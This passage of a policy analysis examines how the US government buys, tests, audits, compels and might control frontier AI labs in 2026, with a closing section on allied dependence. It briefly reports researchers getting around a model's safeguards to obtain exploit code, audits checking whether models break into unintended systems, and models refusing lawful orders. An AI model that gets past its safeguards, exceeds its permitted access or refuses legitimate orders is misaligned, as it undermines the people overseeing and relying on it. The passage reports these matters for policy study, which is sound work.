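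Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations, testing or sharing information about threats. The head of the agency must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

Most of the practical work had deadlines:

| Due | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 (90 days) | An updated directive on autonomous weapons; a policy for AI in national security systems; a classified annex; a plan for secure computing facilities and an AI test range |
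| 3 October 2026 (120 days) | Faster procurement of models from multiple vendors; shared exchanges for data and models; standard testing methods; a joint security strategy; partnerships to help protect labs' technology |

Outsiders can check only some of this, because the annex is secret and the testing methods go to White House officials before any publication. The clearest result so far is that new models are in use. By 10 September the Pentagon had added two labs to GenAI.mil and, according to Vincent, had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Claude. In October Palantir's technology chief said the replacement was complete.

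Toh and Mullins were more doubtful, writing in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. But the reports they cite of trouble removing Claude are from March, which makes them weak evidence about the situation in the autumn.

### Whether the termination rule narrows the choice

The order to use several vendors gives agencies more suppliers, but the order to end some contracts could reduce that number. How many suppliers agencies lose depends on what counts as a pattern of conduct.

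The memorandum does not name Anthropic or say that a usage policy is enough to end a contract. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reads the rule as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A narrower reading would exclude a company that writes restrictions into a contract but can't enforce them, because it has no capability to prevent use. The government could answer that a model trained to refuse certain requests does prevent some uses, which was the D.C. Circuit's main concern about Claude.

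The broad reading removes one of the three leading labs. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the United States benefits from losing a leading AI company's talent and technology. His co-author Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, sees the contract rules as giving the government leverage over companies it cannot outbuild, with several rivals as a hedge (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). The two views are in tension because the hedge weakens each time the government uses the penalty.

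A rule like this could also affect labs that stay. If a lab could lose all its national security work by later objecting to a particular use, it might keep quiet about a weakness in its model that the Pentagon needs to know about. There isn't good evidence yet on whether this happens. Eight companies had accepted lawful-use terms a month before the rule appeared, so suppliers were clearly available on those terms.

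The best defence of the rule is that a supplier who might refuse in a crisis is a poor backup. That is true for the disputed uses, but Claude could still be a good backup for checking software or planning supplies, which Anthropic doesn't object to. The exceptions allow some of this work to continue, but their one-year limit gives an agency little reason to spend months connecting a model it may soon have to remove.

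The rule probably reduces the quality of the Pentagon's options more than their number. The Pentagon still has plenty of companies to choose from, but fewer labs that can produce the best model in any given month.

### Correlated failure

Correlated failure is the loss of several suppliers at once from a shared cause. The risk of it makes a second supplier worth less than its price or quality would suggest.

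In the earlier calculation, two labs' models were each worth 100 or 60 to a ministry with equal probability, and independently of each other. Being able to switch freely was worth 10, because a quarter of the time the current model was bad and the other was good. Now suppose that the labs' results are linked. Each model is still good half the time, but both are good together with probability p:

Gain = (0.5 − p) × 40

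| Chance that both are good | Chance that only the other lab's is good | Gain from free switching |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (independent) | 25% | 10 |
| 40% | 10% | 4 |
| 50% (always rise and fall together) | 0% | 0 |

A ministry that paid 5 a year to keep the second lab ready would gain overall in the first case and lose money in the other two. A second lab is worth more when the two labs take turns in the lead than when their performance is independent. For example, if both were good at the same time in only 10 per cent of cases, the gain would be 16.

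Competition pushes labs towards taking turns, but they also depend on many of the same things. Nearly all use advanced chips made by one company, TSMC, mostly in Taiwan. A blockade of the island would cut the supply to several labs at once, including Google, which designs its own chips but has TSMC make them. Models already running on a classified network would keep working, so the first effect would be a shortage of computing power for new models and new users. Reflection, one of the eight suppliers, has a further link to the chip industry because NVIDIA backs it.

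A cloud service can fail suddenly. In October 2025, a fault at an Amazon data centre region in Virginia disrupted many unrelated websites and apps for hours. A similar fault could take two models on the same government cloud offline at once, even if their makers had nothing else in common. Running the backup on another company's cloud reduces this risk but requires a second set of approvals and connections.

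An integrator can also cut off access to several models at once. If Palantir's software stopped working, Maven's users could lose all the models behind it. The integrator might also choose to restrict them. *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (Reuters, September 2026) relayed a report that Palantir, NVIDIA and the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton could limit or stop their use of advanced models unless Anthropic and OpenAI guaranteed not to misuse the three companies' intellectual property. If Palantir applied such a limit to software it sells to the military, users of that software could lose both labs' models over the same concern.

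Similar training can lead different labs' models to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Those models are now old, so today's rates may differ. But an analyst who checks ChatGPT's answer with Gemini should not treat agreement as two independent opinions. If an enemy's false document fools one model, it may well fool the other.

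Similar contract terms could also lead several suppliers to withdraw at the same time. All the companies in the May agreements accepted any lawful use. If the military did something legal but widely hated, employees at several of them might protest at once, the way Google's employees protested Project Maven. A supplier whose contract had excluded that use from the start would have less reason to leave. The Pentagon objects that such a supplier could not do the excluded work even when it was most needed. A mix of terms would therefore better protect the rest of the military's AI work, but would leave fewer suppliers for the disputed uses.

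A ministry can choose where to host its models and who integrates them, but it can't do much about the concentration of chip-making, at least for years. It therefore makes sense to start by having the two suppliers use different clouds and integrators.

### Remedies for lock-in

A model-neutral interface can make it easier to switch models. It accepts requests in one standard form and translates them for whichever model the ministry has chosen, so programs built on it need fewer changes when the model changes. Defence officials have asked cloud companies for something similar between clouds, and NSPM-11 orders shared exchanges for data and models across several secure networks.

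Building a common interface for several labs' models takes engineering work and means giving up some features. If only one lab's model can handle very long documents, a program that must work with every model can't depend on that ability. Prompts still need retesting when the ministry switches models. If a contractor owns the interface, the ministry may become dependent on the contractor instead. Owning the interface standard, or at least having the right to publish it to the contractor's competitors, would reduce that dependence.

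Rehearsing a switch to another model can reveal problems that the interface does not show. A ministry could move a few real jobs to its backup model every quarter and measure how long it takes to get acceptable results. Without such practice, even starting a switch can be slow. In March 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

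Practice need not cost much. If a ministry always kept 5 per cent of its AI-supported work on the backup, and that work took 20 per cent longer, it would lose about 1 per cent of the staff time involved. It would also pay for the backup's approval and computing. But a drill tests only the failures its planners thought of. Moving one model in a quiet week gives little evidence of how a ministry would cope with losing a whole cloud during a war, and a drill from spring may be out of date by autumn if both labs have released new models.

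Holding a model's weights in government facilities protects against a supplier that leaves suddenly. The ministry needs the weights, enough chips to run them, and a contract that lets it keep using the model after the supply relationship ends. Without that contractual right, it might have a working model that it isn't allowed to use. A government cloud run by a contractor gives some protection, but machines that the ministry owns and operates give more.

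Keeping a stored copy of a model is expensive because the ministry must buy enough computing to run it in a crisis, and much of that computing may stand idle the rest of the time. Labs will also want strict security against theft of the weights. The main limit is that the copy does not improve as newer models are released. Its existing abilities may be enough for translation or summaries, but in cyber operations, where an enemy may have a newer model, it could lose much of its value within months.

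Open-weight models reduce the need to negotiate, because the developer cannot take back the weights once a ministry has downloaded them under a suitable licence. The ministry still has to test the model, host it and fix problems that a commercial supplier would normally handle. Michael called open source a new effort for the Pentagon when he announced the May agreements.

Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones, and a government that refuses to use Chinese weights falls further behind. Developers can stop releasing new open-weight versions at any time. Open-weight models work best as a guaranteed minimum. If every closed supplier withdrew, a ministry with a tested American open-weight model would lose perhaps half a year of progress on general tasks, rather than all access to language models.

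The remedies protect against different losses:

| Remedy | If one lab withdraws | If a shared cloud fails | If the integrator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-neutral interface | Makes it easier to use another approved model | No help if every model is on that cloud | Helps only if others can run the interface |
| Rehearsed switching | Shortens the move | Helps if the drill included another cloud | Helps if staff practised without the integrator |
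| Weights in government facilities | Keeps the current version running | Helps if the machines are separate | The model runs, but its data connections may not |
| Open-weight model | Provides a weaker replacement | Helps if the machines are separate | The model runs, but its data connections may not |

All of these need people in the ministry who can run models, compare them and connect data. Such a team might be cheap by defence standards. A hundred engineers at an assumed $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, less than half the yearly maximum the Pentagon could have spent under its Anthropic agreement. Toh and Mullins argue the government should accept the upfront costs and inefficiencies of building this expertise. The harder part is hiring and keeping the engineers, because the labs can pay them far more.

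NSPM-11 directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers. It also calls for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a group of outside experts who would help the government when needed. Crowell & Moring point out that the memorandum doesn't explain how the reserve will work, on what terms the government may draw on companies' private knowledge, or whether contractors will feel obliged to take part. If many reservists work for the labs, the Pentagon might need advice during a dispute with a supplier from that supplier's own employees, or from those of a rival hoping to replace it. Permanent staff would have fewer conflicts of interest and could carry out the switching drills before a dispute began.

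## Forms of government access to AI labs, from purchase to ownership

A government that buys from several labs can choose among finished models, but it doesn't know what the labs will release next and can't stop a release it considers dangerous. Other forms of access give it some of that knowledge or control. The table orders eight forms by how deeply the state is involved in the lab. The set-up times are rough estimates, and those for the last three are mostly guesses because there is little precedent for using them on a frontier lab.

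| Form | What the state sees and can do | Who can end it | Time to set up | Effect on later choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a service | Sees the model's answers; can use it within the contract | Either side, as the contract allows | Days for ordinary software, 3 to 18 months for a classified network | Builds experience but can cause lock-in |
| Pre-release testing | Sees what an unreleased model can do; can warn the lab | Either side | Weeks to months | Gives time to prepare defences |
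| Mandatory reports and audits | Sees the lab's test results and security measures; can penalise a lab that hides them | Congress, or the president if the duty rests on an executive order | One to several years | Gives later regulators better information |
| Joint work with national laboratories | Sees how a model handles secret science; can help design safeguards | Either side | Months | Trains government experts |
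| Holding the weights | Can run one version, and perhaps study or adapt it | The state, unless the contract sets an end date | Months | Guarantees access to an ageing model; gives thieves another target |
| Compulsion under the Defense Production Act | Can demand priority delivery | The government or a court | Weeks, plus any lawsuit | Secures supply now but may put labs off defence work |
| Control over release | Can delay or block a model | The government or a court; a lab can also ignore an informal request | Days for a request, probably years for a law | Keeps open the choice of releasing the model later |
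| State ownership | Can see everything and set the lab's goals | The state, by selling | Months for a shareholding, longer for a takeover | Gives the most control but may leave no independent labs to return to |

### Testing a model and using it

A safety tester wants to know the worst a model could do, so the ideal test version has few safeguards. A military user wants a reliable model that is approved for a classified network and connected to the right data. Access for testing provides none of this, and a contract to use a current model doesn't let the buyer see future ones.

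US agencies have each kind of access without the other:

| Company | Announced testing agreement | Pentagon agreement for classified networks | Signed the White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, xAI (SpaceX) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| NVIDIA | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Oracle, Reflection | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | Yes |

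Anthropic has agreed to let government testers examine its models, although the Pentagon has excluded it as a supplier. Reflection supplies the Pentagon but has no announced agreement with the government's main testing centre. The Pentagon runs its own security checks on what it installs, but only after the company has finished the model.

### Pre-release testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the main testing programme. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI has since renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp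 change from the administration's earlier preference for fast innovation without guardrails.

The agreements let CAISI test models before and after public release, CIO Dive reports. By May CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* adds that labs supply versions with reduced safeguards. This matters because a model that refuses to explain how to attack a power station may still be able to, and a spy who stole the weights could remove the safeguards and get the explanation.

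CAISI can tell a lab about a problem, but it can't make the lab fix it or delay the release. It also depends on the goodwill of whoever is in office, so Winter and Bullock want Congress to establish the centre in law and give it more money and a wider mission.

President Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyber operations and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director uses the process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials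 to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to those partners, which may be well before the public release. If a lab plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April, the government could have it from the end of January. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A month is enough to run tests and warn the owners of vulnerable software, but probably not for all of them to install fixes.

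The order covers only cyber abilities. A model that was unusually good at designing dangerous biological viruses but mediocre at hacking would not qualify, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

Outsiders can't tell how well the framework works. The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework on time. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that the framework is unclassified but had not been released. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The NSA's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

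The NSA has good reason to hide the benchmarks, since an enemy could learn from them which attacks it worries about. The reason for keeping the rules for companies secret is less clear. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that developers may learn little about how the NSA judged their models and may have limited ability to challenge the result.

The order says that nothing in its testing section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. According to DeCesare's *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean for GovCons* (2026), industry groups welcomed this and OpenAI supported the approach. But Ropes & Gray, another law firm, expects that companies could come to feel obliged to use the new arrangements (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). For example, a bank might refuse to buy a model whose maker had skipped the review. The government would then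 have much of the effect of a licensing system without a law setting its limits.

Giving the job to the NSA also weakens the separation between testing and use. The agency has some of the government's best cyber experts, which makes it a sensible tester, but it also breaks into foreign computers. If a model under test finds a new flaw in widely used software, the NSA could pass it on for repair or keep it for spying. The order sets up a clearinghouse to distribute repairs, and it makes early access subject to limits on use and disclosure, but the details are in a framework that the public can't read.

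### Reports and audits

Under voluntary testing, the government sees only what a lab agrees to show, whereas a reporting rule requires the lab to disclose certain facts. A rule the Biden administration proposed in 2024 would have required companies training the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests and how they protected their model weights from theft and hacking.

The rule's legal foundation was weak. The administration relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply in emergencies, and some conservatives objected that the act didn't extend that far. The rule also depended on an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The government later abandoned the rule, so a change of president ended the option, not industry resistance. A law passed by Congress would have been much harder to undo.

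The Trump administration has chosen voluntary audits instead. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term that here just means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies accepted four layers of checks:

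1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and whether it breaks into systems its operators didn't intend it to enter.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

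The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They then agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

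Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to send the findings to the government, so officials might never learn of a serious problem that an auditor finds.

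The accord could still be useful later. Good auditors are scarce, and a year of paid work for six large companies would train more of them. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, which would be easier for Congress if auditors had already worked out how to do the audits. But if the first audits are superficial, companies will have a reason to defend that standard.

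### National laboratories and model weights

The US Department of Energy owns most of the country's national laboratories, including the three that design and maintain nuclear weapons. Scientists at those three can ask a model questions that an AI lab's own staff can't, because a tester needs secret information to judge whether the model's advice on building a nuclear bomb is right.

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, began testing Claude for nuclear weapons knowledge in 2024. In 2025 they announced software that distinguishes worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, with 96 per cent accuracy in early tests. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for scientists at all three weapons laboratories.

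Joint work helps government experts get to know the models well, and they keep most of that knowledge if the lab leaves. But officials can end the work quickly for unrelated reasons. The nuclear agency issued stop-work orders to Anthropic after the president's ban, even though reducing nuclear risk had nothing to do with the dispute over military use.

Holding a model's weights gives a government more access, but how much more depends on the contract. It might let the government only run the model, or also study its internals or train it further on government data. In either case, the government would still need the lab's training methods, data, chips and staff to build the next model.

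If a government's copy of a model's weights is stolen, deleting the copy won't undo the theft. Winter and Bullock point out that a state's control over how others use a model depends on keeping the weights away from foreign governments. They want the US government to write detailed security standards for the labs and share intelligence about who is trying to steal from them. Each extra copy needs the same protection, so a ministry should hold weights only for models it would need in a crisis.

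### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of other orders. It also allows the government to fund production and demand information from industry. Congress has to renew most of these powers periodically.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the act against Anthropic, so no court has ruled on how it applies to an AI model. How it applies probably depends on what the government demands. An order for the Claude models that Anthropic already sells would be a fairly ordinary use of the act, like moving the Pentagon to the front of a queue for steel. An order to supply Claude without the two contractual restrictions would be more doubtful, because the government would be rewriting the terms of sale.

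An order to retrain Claude to refuse less would be the most doubtful. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could argue that a retrained Claude is a different product. The government might answer that in 2020 President Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to make them, so that order didn't test what happens when a company refuses.

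Compulsion also works badly for research. It is much harder for an official to check whether engineers who oppose an order have done their best work on a model than whether a factory has delivered 1,000 tonnes of steel, and the engineers can resign. The act may therefore secure the current model for a while but not the next few. Other labs might also decide that it is safer never to sell to the military, although the act can apply to them whether or not they sell.

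### Control over release

No US law gives the government a general power to approve AI models before release. The June order doesn't create that power, but it leaves the government's powers under other laws in place. Export rules, for instance, can limit foreign access to a model.

Officials can also simply ask labs to cooperate. In December 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the agency had tried to slow AI work bearing on encryption, and likened this to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA said it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the agency didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. A few days earlier, the White House had said that the companies' recent discoveries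 did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

A request to delay publication could be reasonable. Banks and governments would need years to replace their encryption, and a lab that published a way to break it would leave them exposed. Delay also keeps more options open, because a lab can still publish later but can't take back a result or a model's weights once they are public.

No outsider can check a secret request or appeal against it, and a lab that depends on government contracts may find it hard to refuse. If the NSA were wrong about the danger, or wanted to protect a weakness it was exploiting, the public would not find out. A published rule could set a maximum delay and name someone who could overrule the agency, while keeping the technical details secret.

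Control over release also works only while nobody else has the same thing. In March 1979 the US government won a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case that September after a newspaper published similar information. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, so blocking an American model may give the government a few months to prepare, which can be valuable if it uses the time.

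### State ownership

A government can own part of a lab without running it. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board. A similar stake in an AI lab would bring in money if the lab did well, but it might not let officials see an unreleased model or influence its training.

A full takeover would almost certainly need an act of Congress. The original Defense Production Act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. When President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks. The Constitution also requires fair payment, which for a leading lab would be hundreds of billions of dollars.

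Governments can return companies they have taken over. The United States took over its railways in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in March 1920, with the tracks, trains and most of the workers still in place. But a frontier lab depends more on a fairly small number of researchers, who could leave for a rival or another country during the takeover. The lab might then have little value left if the government tried to sell it two years later.

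### If a lab or an administration stops cooperating

Most of the US government's current access to AI labs depends on both the government and the labs wanting it. Winter and Bullock propose measures meant to be useful in many possible futures, so one test of each measure is how well it would hold up if either side lost interest or turned hostile.

| Measure | If a lab stops cooperating | If an administration stops cooperating |
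|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Ends | Ends, or nobody acts on the results |
| Federal reporting duty set by law | Still works, because a court can enforce it | Weak: reports arrive but officials may ignore them |
| State transparency laws | Still work | Still work unless Congress overrides them |
| Mandatory outside audits | Still work if auditors have a legal right of entry | Partly work if the findings are public |
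| Whistleblower protection | Works well, because staff can report what managers hide | Partly works if staff can also go to Congress or the courts |
| Security standards tied to federal contracts | Bind only labs that want the contracts | The administration can waive them |
| Hiring more experts | They can judge what is public but not enter the lab | The administration can dismiss or ignore them |

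The strongest measures are legal duties with more than one enforcer. California and New York already require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, and a president can't repeal a state law. State laws are a good backup, though Winter and Bullock see them as second-best because states can't securely handle the detailed reports that a federal agency could.

Congress could close this option by barring states from enforcing AI laws. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban, later shortened to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Winter and Bullock argue that such a ban would be hard to reverse, since Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023. They would let Congress override state laws once it has a federal rule to replace them.

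Whistleblower protection is inexpensive and requires little from a lab's managers, but current law has gaps. California's law covers only some of the staff who work on catastrophic risks. A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger even when nobody has broken a law. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws. Releasing a model like that without warning would probably have been legal.

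Contracts look like a weaker way to enforce security standards after the Anthropic dispute. A leading lab can afford to lose a defence contract, so important standards should apply to every lab that trains frontier models, whether or not it has a contract.

Winter and Bullock also suggest that, as a safeguard against an administration that breaks the law, governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, first under agreed tests and then under legislation. This would replace the existing check that soldiers and officials can refuse such orders. But lawyers often disagree about what is legal, and a model will sometimes refuse a lawful order. The D.C. Circuit treated Claude's refusals as a reason to consider it a security risk. The tests would therefore have to focus on clear cases, such as an order to arrest the members of a court.

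### One project or several

Some writers expect a single national project to replace all of these forms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for this view in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI much more capable than people to arrive soon and to decide wars. He argues that private companies can't protect such a technology from China's spies, and that elected leaders, not chief executives, should command it. He also argues that combining the labs' chips and researchers could help the country build a lead and use some of it to work on safety.

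Winter and Bullock describe Aschenbrenner's prediction as a government-run "AGI Manhattan Project" that would cost trillions of dollars and start perhaps in 2027 or 2028. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) In their description, private companies would be forbidden to do the same work. Aschenbrenner was more flexible about the form, and thought the project might be a joint venture between the government, labs and cloud companies, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

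His best argument is about security. A lab that competes for customers has good reasons to spend less on guarding its secrets than the country would want. But the government can raise security at several labs without merging them, and merging them wouldn't guarantee security. Soviet spies stole the design of the bomb from the original Manhattan Project even though it was a single secret project.

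*Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, compares a single project with several separate ones and tentatively opposes merging them. One project would end the race among American labs, which might let them be more careful. However, China might see it as a military programme and race harder. A single project would also be easier to guard but would attract more attention from spies, so security could improve or worsen.

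The main argument for having several projects is that a single one would concentrate power. When labs compete, each limits what the others can charge or demand, and a government that wants to misuse AI has to persuade more than one of them. A single project would put the best models under one chain of command, and whoever controlled it might be able to ignore Congress, the courts or even an election. Aschenbrenner would reply that a few chief executives with the same power would be worse, since nobody voted for them. That is a good reason for public control over the labs, but public control doesn't require a single project.

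Reversibility favours starting with several projects. A government can merge labs later, but it would struggle to recreate independent ones after closing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging now is worth 100 if one project turns out to be better and −100 if it turns out to be worse. The government could instead wait until it knows, and merge only if one project is better, but the delay would then cost *d*. If *q* is the chance that one project is better:

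Merge now = 100*q* − 100(1 − *q*)

Wait = *q*(100 − *d*)

If there is a 50 per cent chance that one project is better, waiting is the better choice whenever the loss from delay is less than 100. Even someone who is 80 per cent sure that one project is better should wait unless the loss is more than 25. Aschenbrenner's case therefore requires both confidence that a single project would be good and a large loss from delay. Delay could cause such a loss if, for example, China would steal the weights in the meantime, which would also be irreversible. The case is stronger still if the government would learn little by waiting.

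*Soft Nationalization* (2024), from the research group Convergence Analysis, argues for a third view, that the US government is unlikely to take over the labs and will instead increase its control through many smaller measures. On this view, a takeover would be slow, expensive and bad for innovation, while contracts, security rules and testing could give officials most of what they want.

Events in 2026 mostly fit this view. Within five months the government expanded its testing agreements, gave the NSA a role in judging unreleased models, ordered agencies to drop some suppliers that resist its policies, and signed the accord. None of these steps came close to a takeover. But the president's ban on Anthropic took effect in an afternoon, so control doesn't have to grow gradually.

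Small steps are usually easier to reverse, since a president can cancel an executive order and a lab can leave a voluntary agreement. But they are harder to notice. Truman's seizure of the steel mills was a single public act, and the owners could take it to court the same day. A lab that agrees to one informal request after another may have nothing to challenge in court, and after a few years its staff and customers may regard the government's approval as normal. One remedy is to give each new power an end date, so that Congress has to vote to keep it.

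## Democracies without a leading AI lab of their own

The Pentagon and Anthropic were subject to the same legal system in their dispute, and Anthropic could sue the government that had excluded it. A ministry in an allied country has less influence over such decisions. It depends on both the company that makes the model and that company's government, which answers to other voters and may restrict the model for reasons unrelated to the ally.

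Most democracies have no leading AI lab of their own. The United States and China control about nine-tenths of the computing capacity behind frontier AI, and their developers made all 50 of the top-ranked models. These figures come from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and are cited in *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

### Britain's route to Claude

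According to Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, the UK Ministry of Defence gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir. Anthropic trains the model, and Palantir connects it to its own software, which British staff use. Both companies are American, so the US government can interrupt the supply at either one. It can restrict what Anthropic exports, or set rules for Palantir's much larger business with the Pentagon and so change what Palantir offers everyone else.

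The supply chain risk designation of March 2026 put pressure on Palantir. It covered the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work on them, so it did not bar the use of Claude in a purely British system. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic would have stopped Palantir from supplying Claude to anyone, but a court suspended it within a month. Palantir could still have decided that supporting Claude for smaller customers was not worth the trouble when its biggest customer was dropping it.

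Systems that allies share with the United States were more exposed. Rosen points to NATO and Five Eyes members that had built Anthropic's models into joint programmes. (Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.) It was unclear whether these allies could lawfully keep using the models, how soon Washington might want them removed, and who would pay. Rosen wrote soon after the designation and described risks, not a loss of service in Britain.

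Allies also had little stake in the disputed terms. Anthropic wanted to prevent mass surveillance of Americans. Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon nor OpenAI's prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners, a practice that has worried allied governments for years.

### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order applied inside and outside the United States, even to the company's foreign employees. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic supplied to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both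 models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work and that weaker models could do the same. The government worried that hostile intelligence services would use the models' hacking abilities. A note by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), finds a factual basis for that worry but no precedent for responding with a licence requirement that covered every foreigner in the world.

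Two weeks later the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, starting with American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June it withdrew the order, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, after about 19 days. In return, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to new models and quick warnings about ways to bypass their safeguards, but it made no matching promise to allied governments.

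The order made no exception for any country. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, by contrast, would have restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights while giving 18 close allies preferential treatment. The Trump administration never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rescission also removed the export category for model weights.

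The June order's licence requirements are therefore no longer in force, but the government has not given up the power it used to impose them. It is uncertain whether the government has that power. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. It also notes that Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate such access. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order, but a court may see no need to decide the case now that the order is gone.

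Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the order arrived, so few defence systems can have depended on it. The episode is good evidence of how fast Washington can cut allies off, but not of how much damage a cut-off would do.

OpenAI also held back the general release of GPT-5.6 that summer at the government's request, and the Commerce Department cleared it after twelve days, according to *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (informationmatters, 2026). The newsletter quotes a House of Commons committee's warning that Britain could find its access to AI "cut off at the whim of its partners". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly gave other G7 leaders a similar warning, according to *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* (Ferren).

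### Who decides on access

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* is a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. She sees the order as a sign of "securitisation", in which officials treat an issue as so grave a threat that a small group may settle it outside ordinary politics. Hurel accepts that frontier models matter to national security, but she objects that a few people in Washington and at the labs now decide who may use them, by criteria nobody else can see.

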